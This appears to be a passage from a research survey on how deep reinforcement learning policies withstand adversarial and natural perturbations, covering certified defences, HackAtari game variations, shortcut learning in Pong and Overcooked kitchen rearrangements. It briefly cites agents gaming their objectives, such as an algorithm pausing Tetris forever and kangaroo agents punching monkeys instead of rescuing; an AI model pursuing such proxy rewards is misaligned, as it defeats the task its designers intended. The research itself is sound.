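A guarantee about the score is much harder to obtain. Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved that the adversary can lower a policy's expected return by at most α times the largest change it can cause in the action probabilities, where

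$$\alpha = 2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] r_{\max}$$

and r_max is the largest possible reward or loss in one step. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and points worth 1, α is 19,802. For a policy that always picks one definite action, the largest change in probability is either 0 or 1. If no permitted frame ever changes the action, the theorem rules out any loss. If even one does, it allows a loss of 19,802, although discounted returns in such a game can't differ by more than 200. The theorem gives a reason to penalize changes of action, but it says little about the score of a policy that is only mostly certified. Zhang, Chen and colleagues say that for most tasks a certified reward is impossible.

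A certificate also covers only perturbations up to the size used to calculate it. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) reports that in RoadRunner, the certified share of a RADIAL policy's actions fell from 99.4% at the smallest size tested to zero at the two larger ones. A policy may still play well without a certificate, but this is not guaranteed. Oikarinen and colleagues found that in Pong, SA-DQN kept a perfect score against perturbations of 3/255 but fell to −19.75 at 5/255, where RADIAL still scored 21.

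Natural changes are far outside these limits. Adding 20 to every pixel, as in the mildest brightness setting of the previous section, is 20 times the permitted change. Shifting the picture by one pixel can turn a black pixel at the edge of an object white, which is a change of 255 steps. A certified policy can therefore fail after a shift without contradicting its certificate, which only covers changes within the limits.

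### BankHeist and Pong

Korkmaz applied the six natural changes to policies trained with SA-DDQN, RADIAL and standard Double DQN in two games, using the same settings as before. The table gives the impact, which is the share of the possible score that each policy lost.

| Change | BankHeist: SA-DDQN | BankHeist: RADIAL | BankHeist: standard | Pong: SA-DDQN | Pong: RADIAL | Pong: standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
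| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Compression | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Shift | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Adversarial training failed to protect these policies against most of the changes, but the table doesn't show that it made them worse. SA-DDQN lost less than the standard policy in five of the twelve comparisons, more in four and the same in three. RADIAL lost more in seven and less in three. Apart from blur, most of these differences are too small to matter, and settings where every policy fails can't be used to compare their robustness.

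The exception is blur in BankHeist, where the standard policy lost 98.3% of its score, the RADIAL policy lost 98.5%, and the SA-DDQN policy lost 0.3%. A policy that has learned to ignore tiny changes in single pixels may rely more on large shapes, which survive a blur. This explanation is at best incomplete, because RADIAL also trains policies to ignore those changes. If the training method caused the difference, an independent policy trained with SA-DDQN might react to blur in the same way, so the reaction might not identify a particular policy.

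### Changing the strength

The claim that standard policies are more robust therefore rests mainly on a second experiment, in which Korkmaz varied the strength of compression, brightness, rotation and contrast. Weaker changes allow a more informative comparison because they don't ruin every policy. Brightness increases between 3.1 and 20 ruined the adversarially trained policy but hardly affected the standard one. Korkmaz reports that the standard policy was also more robust to the other changes over a wide range of strengths.

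Neither the text nor the caption identifies the game or the adversarial training method, so the results could come from one game and one adversarially trained policy. They also leave out shifts, perspective changes, and blur, the change SA-DDQN did best against.

The lower end of the brightness range is surprising. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, as the settings in the main table suggest, an attacker limited to changes of 5/255 could add 3.1 to every pixel. Oikarinen and colleagues tested policies against attacks with that limit. In BankHeist, SA-DQN still scored 1,130 and RADIAL 1,182.5, and in Pong RADIAL lost nothing. Only SA-DQN in Pong collapsed, so it fits Korkmaz's result best. The comparison is not conclusive, because an attack can miss a harmful perturbation and Korkmaz may have tested different policies.

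A standard policy can tolerate 20 steps of extra brightness and still fail completely under a computed perturbation of one step. The computed perturbation makes many small effects add up, while brightening moves all the pixels the same way and may hardly affect the difference between two Q-values. Adversarial training could plausibly make a policy less vulnerable to computed perturbations and more vulnerable to brightening, but a sweep over unnamed games is weak evidence that it usually does.

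### Later evidence

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Is Neither Robust nor Safe* (Korkmaz, 2024) restates the conclusion more strongly, but it reprints the earlier sweeps and contains no new experiment on natural changes. It also repeats results in which Korkmaz computed perturbations on standard policies and applied them to SA-DDQN policies. The impact was 1.0 in Pong and 0.758 in BankHeist, compared with 0.019 and 0.061 for random noise. SA-DDQN's protection evidently has limits, but these perturbations are not natural, and the table has no figures for standard policies under the same attack. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) cites the 2023 paper for the claim that certified policies generalize worse.

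An appendix to *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is the closest thing to an independent replication. It tests four of Korkmaz's changes in Pong and in Freeway, a game where the player guides a chicken across a busy road. The tests cover standard policies, SA-DQN policies and a defence called DMBP, which restores each frame before the policy receives it. DMBP does this with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. The table gives the scores, where higher is better.

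| Change | Pong: standard | Pong: SA-DQN | Pong: DMBP | Freeway: standard | Freeway: SA-DQN | Freeway: DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 27.2 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 20 | 18 | 27 | 33.2 |
| Rotation by 1° | −20 | −18 | 14.6 | 26.6 | 21 | 27.6 |
| Shift by one pixel | −21 | −21 | 17.8 | 26 | 24 | 27.2 |

SA-DQN scored higher than the standard policy in five of the eight comparisons and lower in two. The largest difference was in Pong after the brightness and contrast change, where the standard policy lost every point and SA-DQN won. In Freeway, SA-DQN did better under blur but worse under rotation and shift. Its lower scores may partly reflect a lower baseline, because Zhang, Chen and colleagues' SA-DQN policy scored 30 in Freeway without any attack, while the standard policy scored 34.

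These results also cover only two games, and most of the standard and SA-DQN scores didn't vary at all between runs, which suggests that the runs repeated essentially the same game. This is too little evidence to establish that adversarial training helps against natural changes in general. The results do show that its effect depends on the game and the change, which is hard to reconcile with Korkmaz's general claim that standard policies are more robust.

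Researchers do not usually test robust training on natural changes. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) still use the SA penalty and RADIAL as main reference methods, and both methods address perturbations of the policy's observations.

### New levels and a pair of competing agents

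Policies also have to cope with unfamiliar layouts and backgrounds. Procgen, a collection of games with program-generated levels, lets researchers train a policy on some levels and test it on others. Oikarinen and colleagues used RADIAL with PPO to train policies on 200 levels in each of three games. Without an attack, these policies scored no better than ordinary PPO on the full range of levels: 26.08 against 26.09 in FruitBot, 6.66 against 6.65 in CoinRun, and 3.85 against 4.22 in Jumper. On the training levels they did worse in all three games. RADIAL therefore didn't help the policies play unfamiliar levels, but their resistance to small perturbations did carry over to those levels. Under attacks of 5/255 on the full range of FruitBot levels, RADIAL with PPO scored 25.81 and ordinary PPO scored 8.51.

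Xie and Zhang (2025), in *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied adversarial pressure inside the network instead. They train two agents together. Each has an encoder, which turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a policy network, which turns those numbers into action probabilities. Both encoders process a frame from agent 1's game. Agent 1's policy network then reads the numbers from agent 2's encoder, and training rewards it for acting as it would with its own encoder. Agent 2's policy network reads the numbers from agent 1's encoder, and here training rewards agent 1 for causing as large a change as possible. The two agents then swap roles. The loss for agent 1 is

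$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{RL}}+\alpha\left(D_{\text{own}}-D_{\text{other}}\right)$$

where L_RL is the ordinary PPO loss, each D measures how much a policy network's action probabilities change when it reads the other encoder, and α sets the weight of this contest. While agent 1 attacks, agent 2's policy network stays fixed, but both encoders can change.

Xie and Zhang want a policy to act the same way whenever two pictures show the same situation in different styles. They can't train for this directly because the game doesn't provide matching pairs of pictures, so they use the difference between the two encoders' outputs as a substitute. There is no guarantee that this difference resembles the way backgrounds vary between levels. Their theory gives a lower bound on performance across all levels, but the bound subtracts a term that shrinks as the training levels make up more of the total.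 With 500 training levels out of a practically unlimited number, that term is almost as large as it can be, so the bound guarantees very little.

The experimental results are stronger. Xie and Zhang trained agents on 500 levels in each of eight games and tested them on the full range of levels. The average score was 2.87 for PPO and about 5.5 for each of the paired agents. Scores rose from 1.0 to 8.0 on FruitBot and from 0.5 to about 8 on BigFish, and these two games account for around 70% of the total gain. Scores barely changed on Dodgeball and fell from 3.16 to about 2.75 on CaveFlyer.

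These scores are averages over all of training, so an agent that learns faster gets a higher score even if it ends up no better. Xie and Zhang also report improved performance on the training levels, so some of the gain on new levels may reflect better learning. Their results show that adversarial pressure during training need not prevent a policy from generalizing, but they don't refute Korkmaz's results, because Xie and Zhang did not test tilted, blurred or brightened screens.

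### The choice of perturbation set

SA-DDQN and RADIAL train a policy to act consistently over a set of altered frames, and what the training achieves depends largely on which frames are in that set. If each pixel can change by at most 1/255, the set contains every combination of these tiny changes but no tilted or shifted screens.

Raising the limit is not a good way to include changes such as one-pixel shifts, because the limit would have to cover the full range of brightness. That would permit every possible picture, and only a policy that ignored the screen could act consistently over all of them. Smaller increases can also reduce performance. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning* reports that RADIAL's normal score dropped markedly when it was trained with a larger limit, although the paper's own method, CAR-DQN, held up better.

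A more practical set would contain only the changes expected in use, such as every rotation up to 5°. These frames may differ greatly from the original pixel by pixel, but only the angle of rotation varies. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest extending RADIAL to changes in contrast and brightness, and acknowledge that the existing method does not address changing environment conditions. For image classifiers, Robey's *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024) contrasts training on small perturbations with training on models of natural variation.

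The DMBP defence shows the effect of training on the kind of change used in the test. Trained only on clean frames, it coped with rotations of 1° and shifts of one pixel. After further training with random rotations or shifts, it scored 20 in Pong with the screen tilted by 3°, and 18.8 with the screen shifted two pixels in one direction and one pixel in the other.

Robustness depends on the range of strengths used in training as well as the kind of change. In experiments with computed perturbations, *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* found that policies trained against one strength resisted that strength but failed to resist much weaker or stronger perturbations. Policies trained on randomly chosen strengths were robust over a wider range. Training on a single angle of tilt might similarly leave a policy vulnerable to other angles, though the paper did not test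 this.

Changes to the dynamics need a different kind of perturbation set. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that their adversary alters only observations, and that an adversary that alters how the environment responds to actions would better model changes in mass or length. *Keep on Going* (2025) reports that adversarial training made simulated humanoid robots more robust in environments with randomized conditions. But SA-DDQN and RADIAL penalize changing the action, which would not suit changes to the dynamics because the best action may change with them.

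## Atari agents in simplified versions of their games

A policy may score badly in an altered game because the game has become harder. Researchers can rule out this explanation by making the game easier instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) does so with HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 altered versions of Atari games. Agents trained with six algorithms lost much of their score in most of the versions tested, while people usually did better than in the original game. The agents often fail completely, but the comparison with people is weaker than the title suggests.

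### Editing a game's memory

An Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, which store values such as object positions and the score. HackAtari runs the original game in an emulator, a program that imitates the console, and overwrites selected bytes during play. These edits can change an object's color or keep an enemy from appearing, while the rest of the program runs as before.

In Pong, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball up and down constantly. HackAtari's "lazy enemy" version holds the paddle still while the ball is travelling towards the agent. The agent still has to meet the ball, and the opponent is no stronger, so an agent that follows the ball should do at least as well as before.

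Editing the memory can only change what is stored there, so most edits remove or freeze something. In Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to rescue her child, an edit can remove the monkeys that attack her but cannot move the ladders. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites 45 games from scratch so that researchers can change any rule directly. The remakes look and play almost like the originals, but Delfosse and colleagues warn that small differences in implementation prevent policies from transferring directly between the two simulators.

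### Results by algorithm

The first release, *HackAtari* (2024), had 50 variations of 16 games. For the 2025 study, the HackAtari team tested 32 variations of 17 games. Most agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames, or over 900 hours of play at normal speed. Each played 30 episodes of every version, ten with each of three random seeds. A quarter of the time, the emulator repeated the previous action instead of taking the agent's chosen one, so memorizing a fixed sequence of moves would not work. Scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results.

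The algorithms were DQN, three later variants of it (C51, i-DQN and MDQN), PPO and IMPALA. IMPALA collects experience from many copies of a game at once and sends it to a central learner, which corrects for the slightly outdated policies that produced it. The table shows scores before and after some of the changes.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: lazy enemy | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
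| Boxing: player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped at the edge | 27 → 6 | 31 → 39 | 33 → 11 |
| Fishing Derby: fish on different sides | 32 → −90 | 41 → −98 | 34 → 27 |
| Kangaroo: no danger | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
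| Space Invaders: shields moved by three | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| StarGunner: mountains removed | 59,269 → 50,838 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 |

IMPALA coped best overall. It lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games chosen for the comparison with people, yet its average across all the variations stayed above the level of an expert human. (The raw scores show such a loss in only nine games, but the study also subtracts the score of random play.) The average uses the human-normalized score,

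$$\text{HNS}=\frac{A-R}{\lvert H-R\rvert}$$

where A is the agent's score, R the score of random play and H that of an expert. An agent with a normalized score of 4 can lose 60% of it and still be at 1.6, well above the expert's 1. The interquartile mean also ignores the worst quarter of results, where a collapse to zero would fall.

The HackAtari team suggest that IMPALA's parallel data collection and smoother updates may explain its advantage. They did not test this, and the agents differed in other ways. The IMPALA agents came from a public collection and ran in different software, while the team trained the PPO agents themselves. Before the change to Pong, IMPALA was also by far the weakest of the three agents in the table.

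No algorithm was best in every simplified game. In Freeway, the road-crossing game, PPO did better than usual with the cars stopped at the edge but badly in the other stopped-car version, while IMPALA did the reverse. In Fishing Derby, i-DQN kept 20 of its 32 points, whereas DQN and MDQN fell to about −90. These differences come from a few trained policies per algorithm, so they may partly reflect those particular policies rather than the algorithms.

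A policy's score can drop sharply for reasons other than misreading the screen. In Kangaroo, agents earn points by punching monkeys and neglect the rescue, so removing the monkeys removes their source of points. Similarly, in Seaquest, where a submarine shoots enemies and rescues divers, PPO's score fell from 1,836 to 0 when the enemies were removed. The Kangaroo result still shows that the policy had not learned the intended task, but this failure differs from losing at Boxing after a change of colour. Delfosse and colleagues caution that some modifications alter the objective, the difficulty or the best policy, which makes comparisons ambiguous. Their own PPO agents, trained on 15 of the remade games, also scored lower under most modifications, including some that only changed how objects looked.

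### The comparison with people

To check that the variations were easier, the HackAtari team recruited people through the online research platform Prolific. The main text gives the number of participants as both 128 and 134. According to the appendix, 160 people finished and the team kept 128 of them. Each person played one of 15 games, so each game had only eight or nine players. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for another 15 minutes, and then played one variation for 15 minutes.

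People's scores rose sharply in 11 games and noticeably in two. They fell slightly in BankHeist, where two banks became police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze changed. The team define a simplification as a variation in which human performance does not deteriorate, so only 13 of the 15 variations they call simplifications meet their definition.

The people could also learn during the test, while the agents' networks were frozen. Fifteen minutes is about 54,000 frames, which is long enough to notice that the opponent in Pong has stopped moving and to adjust. Everyone played the original first, so practice could have raised the later score even if the variation was no easier. Fatigue could have lowered it, and the team attribute part of the drop in Ms. Pac-Man to this. Comparing first episodes, or giving the agents 54,000 frames of further training, would have made the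 conditions more alike.

The measure of change also favours beginners. It is

$$PC=\frac{(M_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{new}})-(M_{\text{old}}-R_{\text{old}})}{\lvert M_{\text{old}}-R_{\text{old}}\rvert}$$

where M is the player's score, R is the score of random play, and "old" and "new" refer to the original game and the variation. In Pong, people averaged −15.2 in the original and −12.2 against the lazy enemy. If random play scores about −21 in both versions, that is a gain of 3 points on a base of 5.8, or 52%. DQN's fall from 19 to −15 is a loss of 85%. Yet the people were still losing heavily, only about three points better off than DQN, and IMPALA beat their average by 18 points.

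Subtracting the score of random play does not correct for a change in how many points objects are worth. In the Asterix variation, random play scored 2,063 points instead of 219. A player who collected as many objects as before could therefore appear several times better. IMPALA's score rose from 3,543 to 240,218 in this variation, but that increase is weak evidence of how well it adapted.

The study shows that people with under half an hour of practice could usually cope with changes that ruined policies with hundreds of hours of training, though it doesn't measure how far agents are from human intelligence in general. The agents' scores alone show that the policies are fragile. A Pong policy that goes from winning by 19 points to losing by 15 against a less active opponent has not learned simply to follow the ball.

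### A shortcut in Pong

The proposed cause is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a pattern that works in training but that the task doesn't depend on. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of an algorithm that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing, and suggests that shortcuts also partly explain adversarial examples. In reinforcement learning, the shortcut can be in the goal an agent pursues, as when the kangaroo punches monkeys instead of rescuing her child, or in the information it uses to pursue the right goal.

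*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports a shortcut of the second kind in Pong. Because the opponent's paddle follows the ball, the two are almost always at the same height. A policy could choose its direction by either of these rules:

$$a_{\text{ball}}=\operatorname{sign}(y_{\text{ball}}-y_{\text{own}}),\qquad a_{\text{paddle}}=\operatorname{sign}(y_{\text{opponent}}-y_{\text{own}})$$

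Here y is an object's height, and the agent moves up if the result is positive and down if it is negative. During training the two rules nearly always give the same move, so the reward does little to favor the first. Suppose the lazy enemy stops at height 80 while the ball heads for height 30. The first rule takes the agent to the ball, and the second takes it to 80, where it misses.

*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had earlier reported a similar result with agents trained against two hand-written Pong opponents. One opponent followed the ball only when it was approaching, much like the lazy enemy, and the other followed it all the time. Agents trained against the second learned to win more convincingly, often reaching 21 points after about 6,000 training iterations. But they seemed to be using its paddle as an extra guide to the ball, which made them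 unsuitable for playing against people.

A saliency map may not expose such a shortcut. It marks the parts of a picture that most affect a policy's output, for example by blurring each small area and measuring how much the output changes. If the map highlights the ball and both paddles, the policy looks sensible, because a good player might watch all three. But the map doesn't show which rule connects them to the action. Ordinary play doesn't show this either, as long as the shortcut and a sensible rule produce the same move. Stopping the opponent's paddle makes them produce different moves.

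Saliency maps can still raise suspicions about what a policy relies on. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), they showed that a Pong agent paid little attention to anything except its own paddle as the ball approached. The agent won over 95% of its games, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. The researchers inferred that it was exploiting the predictable movements of the ball and its particular opponent.

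That suggests another explanation for failures against the lazy enemy. A policy may depend on familiar sequences of play, and an opponent that stops in unusual places disrupts those sequences even if the policy never uses the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) describes a DQN agent that perfected a similar kill shot against the built-in opponent. When the researchers changed the opponent's behaviour during training, the agent learned more robust skills. This change would work under either explanation, since it breaks the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball and also varies the play.

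Hiding the opponent separates the explanations better, because the ball and the invisible paddle behave as before. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) reports that agents' scores drop in this test too, which supports the idea that they use the opponent's paddle as a guide. Newer results show that this is not true of every policy.

### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

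One possible remedy is to give a policy a description of the objects on the screen. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) blanks out every pixel that doesn't belong to an object. Other agents receive a list of object types and positions. SCoBots, introduced in the paper that reported the Pong shortcut, base their decisions on human-readable quantities and can use a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests.

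The HackAtari team found that such agents were robust to colour changes but usually failed when the gameplay changed. In Boxing with a red player, PPO's score fell from 99 to −1, while the score of an agent that saw the game with the background blanked out fell only from 94 to 80. The decision-tree SCoBots lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games, the best result among the object-based agents. A list of objects leaves out irrelevant visual details but still includes the height of the opponent's paddle, so agents can still use the Pong shortcut.

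Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, changed how the list gives positions. Instead of measuring from a corner of the screen, they measure from an anchor, usually the object the player controls. If p is an object's position, q the anchor's, and the whole scene moves by b, then

$$(p+b)-(q+b)=p-q$$

so the policy receives exactly the same input as before. They tested this with a simple network and with a transformer, a network that can weigh the relations between items in a set. They call the transformer version ORBiT. The table gives the average loss over ten HackAtari variations and the scores in Pong with the opponent hidden.

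| Agent's input and network | Average loss | Pong, normal | Pong, opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, PPO | 7% | 17 | 17 |
| Screen positions, simple network | 62% | 18 | −19 |
| Screen positions, transformer | 30% | 18 | −20 |
| Relative positions, simple network | 7% | 18 | 18 |
| Relative positions, transformer (ORBiT) | 4% | 13 | 14 |

The agents that used screen positions behaved as the shortcut explanation predicts. The pixel agent did not need to see its opponent, so a Pong policy can learn the shortcut but doesn't have to. Using relative positions cannot have removed the shortcut, because the opponent's height relative to the agent's paddle is as good a guide as the ball's. Relative positions may make it easier to learn to follow the ball directly, since the ball's relative height already gives the direction to move.

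Pixel agents can still fail badly despite the small average losses. When Derstroff and colleagues merely shifted the picture, the pixel agents lost 88% of their performance, while ORBiT lost about 1%. A new maze in Ms. Pac-Man cut the pixel agent's score from 3,907 to 466 and ORBiT's from 2,449 to 214. An interquartile mean can hide such failures. The ten variations also differ from most of those in the human comparison, so the 7% loss cannot be compared directly with the collapses of 2025.

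Both studies swapped the fighters' starting positions in Boxing, so their results can be compared more closely there. The score of the 2025 study's PPO agent fell from 99 to 57, while that of the 2026 study's agent fell only from 92 to 91. The first agent trained for 200 million frames and the second for 40 million, and their training may have differed in other ways too. The algorithm alone therefore does not determine how a policy reacts to a changed game.

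## Rearranged scenes: a cooking game and robot arms

An agent's surroundings can also change when someone moves or adds an object, while the picture stays clear and the rules stay the same. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, tested this in a cooking game. Trained agents lost most of their score when a few ordinary objects were placed at random before play began. The evidence from robot arms is more mixed. Large models trained on varied data often work despite stray objects and new lighting, but many fail when the camera or the target object has moved.

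### Three changes to a kitchen

In the game Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen. They put onions in a pot, dish out the soup when it is ready and carry it to a serving point. Wang and Liu used a single policy to control both cooks. The policy receives 26 numbers for each square of the kitchen instead of pixels. Together these numbers describe the scene completely, so blur and tilt cannot cause the policy's failures.

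Wang and Liu divide the state into the agent's own part, sᵃ, and the environment's part, sᵉ, which includes whatever is on the counters. An environmental state perturbation changes only sᵉ, and only before the first step. The new arrangement must also be reachable, meaning that ordinary play from the standard start could have produced it. A cook can put an onion on a counter, so the attacker may do so too, but the attacker can't move a wall. The attacker's problem is

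$$\min_{\hat s^e_0\in\hat{\mathcal S}^e}\;\rho(\pi,\hat s^e_0,s^a_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(s^e_0,\hat s^e_0)\le\epsilon$$

where ρ is the expected total reward of policy π, the hat marks the altered arrangement, and the set under "min" contains the reachable arrangements. D is the smallest number of unit changes that turns one arrangement into the other. A unit change is an onion on an empty counter, a dish on an empty counter, or any number of onions in an empty pot. All counters start empty, so there is nothing to remove. Wang and Liu set ε to 3.

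Any of these arrangements could also come about by accident, so they count as natural changes.

Playing full games from every possible arrangement would take too long, so Wang and Liu estimate the damage from recordings of normal play. If a* is the action the policy preferred at a recorded step, the estimate for an arrangement is

$$J(\hat s^e_0)=\sum_{t}\frac{\partial \pi(a^*_t\mid s^a_t,s^e_t)}{\partial s^e_t}\,(s^e_0-\hat s^e_0)$$

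Suppose at one step the policy chooses "move left" with probability 0.9, and this probability falls at a rate of 0.3 per onion on a certain counter. The formula predicts that one onion there would lower the probability to 0.6, so the step adds 0.3 to J. One gradient calculation per step covers every possible placement. The attacker adds up the predicted falls for each placement across steps and combines the placements with the highest totals, leaving out any that often occur in normal play.

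This first-order estimate is crude. It extrapolates the effect of a whole onion from that of an infinitesimal change, and it assumes that the onion stays in place while the cooks continue as before. It also measures how much probability the policy's preferred actions lose, which is only a proxy for lost reward.

### Random and chosen placements

Wang and Liu attacked two kinds of PPO-trained agent. Self-play agents learn by controlling both cooks, while fictitious co-play agents learn alongside a varied group of partners, here four separately trained policies saved at three levels of skill. Wang and Liu trained five agents of each kind and played 100 games from every altered start. The attack greatly reduced scores in all six kitchen layouts, and in two of them the self-play agents scored almost zero. The co-play agents did better under attack, which Wang and Liu attribute to the wider range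 of situations in their training.

The exact scores in the table are for the same kinds of agent after Wang and Liu trained them further through self-play, for a fair comparison with their defence.

| Layout | Self-play: normal | Self-play: random | Self-play: chosen | Co-play: normal | Co-play: random | Co-play: chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 341.8 | 88.4 | 36.8 | 365.6 | 234.7 | 121.3 |
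| Cross | 399.5 | 36.1 | 5.0 | 399.2 | 75.8 | 19.4 |
| Double Rings | 325.2 | 54.1 | 39.4 | 327.6 | 44.5 | 37.7 |
| Double Counters | 304.7 | 29.8 | 9.3 | 324.4 | 37.8 | 6.6 |
| Matrix | 320.6 | 46.9 | 10.8 | 307.6 | 16.8 | 1.0 |
| Clear Division | 549.5 | 23.5 | 4.9 | 631.0 | 45.6 | 5.1 |

Random placements hurt the self-play agents almost as much as placements the attacker chose. Averaged over the six layouts, random placements removed 88% of these agents' score and chosen ones removed 95%. By this stage the co-play agents had a large advantage only in Coordination Ring, one of the simpler kitchens.

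Wang and Liu also tested placements chosen against one of the original agents on the other four agents of its kind. These placements harmed the other agents more than random placements did, but less than they harmed the agent they were chosen for. Independent policies therefore share part of this weakness, but part of it seems specific to each policy.

Retrained agents scored several times as much as the original agents in the altered kitchens. This suggests that only part of the original agents' loss came from the object on the counter getting in the cooks' way, which could lower any policy's score.

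### Boosted Adversarial Training

An agent that delivers no soup from the altered starts earns no reward, so continuing reinforcement learning from those starts gives it nothing to learn from. Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT) therefore adds a stage of supervised learning before the reinforcement learning.

For each agent, Wang and Liu take the five most harmful arrangements the attack finds and five random ones. They record 20 games from the normal start and make an altered copy of each recorded state by adding the objects to it. They then train a copy of the old policy on both sets of states. It learns to reproduce the old policy's action probabilities and estimates of future reward on the normal states, and to act on the altered states much as the old policy did before the objects were added.

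The match on altered states is deliberately loose, because an exact match could teach the policy to ignore the objects altogether. Wang and Liu soften the target probabilities with a temperature T:

$$\pi^T(a)=\frac{e^{z_a/T}}{\sum_b e^{z_b/T}}$$

Here z is the network's raw score for an action. With T at 1.5, action probabilities of 90% and 10% become roughly 81% and 19%. The estimates of future reward may also differ from the old ones by up to 5% without penalty.

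The supervised stage teaches the policy to cook at a basic level in the altered kitchens. Reinforcement learning then continues for 8 million steps, compared with 10 million in the original training, on a mix of normal and altered starts.

Wang and Liu compared BAT with RADIAL, the adversarial training method described earlier, and with "diversified start", which simply trains agents on the same mixture of starts that BAT uses. These are the average scores over the six layouts.

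| Training | Normal | Random placements | Chosen placements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, extra training | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| Co-play, extra training | 393 | 76 | 32 |
| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Diversified start | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| BAT after self-play | 418 | 249 | 164 |
| BAT after co-play | 454 | 293 | 194 |

BAT improved play even in the unaltered kitchen. With random placements, agents trained with self-play and BAT kept about 60% of their normal score, while self-play agents given only extra training kept 12%.

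Much of this gain comes from the varied starts. Diversified start, which has no supervised stage, kept about half of the normal score with random placements. With chosen placements, it beat BAT after self-play in two layouts, Coordination Ring and Double Rings, and nearly matched it in Matrix. The supervised stage is most useful when someone already has a trained policy and doesn't want to train a new one from scratch.

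RADIAL gave little protection, and its normal score was a third lower than ordinary self-play's. Wang and Liu had trained it only against changes of up to 1/255 in each input. With chosen placements, it still scored higher than ordinary self-play in five of the six layouts. This is further evidence against the general claim that adversarial training makes policies more fragile to natural changes.

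### Reinforcement learning for a robot arm

The Overcooked agents had always started with the same empty counters. Vision-language-action models now often control robot arms. They take camera images and a written instruction as input and output movements. Developers usually start with a network already trained on large collections of images, text and robot recordings, then fine-tune it on demonstrations of a particular task. This fine-tuning is supervised learning, because the model imitates recorded actions.

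Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RLinf-Co*, tested whether reinforcement learning in simulation makes such a model more robust on a real robot. They fine-tuned a model called π0.5 to pick up an object and put it in a bowl. One version learned only from 50 human demonstrations on the real arm. A second learned from these and 1,000 simulated demonstrations. The third, RL-Co, started in the same way as the second and then practised in the simulator by reinforcement learning, with the loss

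$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{RL}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}(\mathcal D_{\text{real}})$$

The second term penalizes departures from the real demonstrations, and β sets its weight. Without that term, success on the real robot fell from 81% to 40%, even though the policy kept improving in the simulator.

The team then either replaced the toy fruit and vegetables with unfamiliar objects, such as bowls and gloves, or started the gripper 5 cm away from its usual position and turned it by 30°. The table gives success rates, with the drop in percentage points in brackets.

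| Training | Normal | Unseen objects | Unseen starting poses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 71.9% | 25.0% (46.9) | 40.0% (31.9) |
| Real and simulated demonstrations | 68.8% | 31.3% (37.5) | 55.0% (13.8) |
| RL-Co | 81.3% | 56.3% (25.0) | 70.0% (11.3) |

With unseen objects, RL-Co had the highest success rate and the smallest drop. For starting poses, its drop was only 2.5 points smaller than that of supervised training on the same mix of demonstrations, which is too little to mean much. The percentages are consistent with as few as 16 trials per result for unseen objects and 20 for starting poses, and with 20 trials, one success changes the success rate by five points. Each row also comes from one selected policy, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the variation between training runs would take more independently trained policies.

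To test whether RL-Co did better merely because the simulator gave it better data, the team used another task, opening a drawer. They recorded a policy trained by reinforcement learning and used the recordings for supervised training, with about the same total amount of simulated experience. Success on the real robot rose from 10% to 20%, while RL-Co reached 65%. Practice therefore helped more than the recordings, though this comparison used only the normal conditions.

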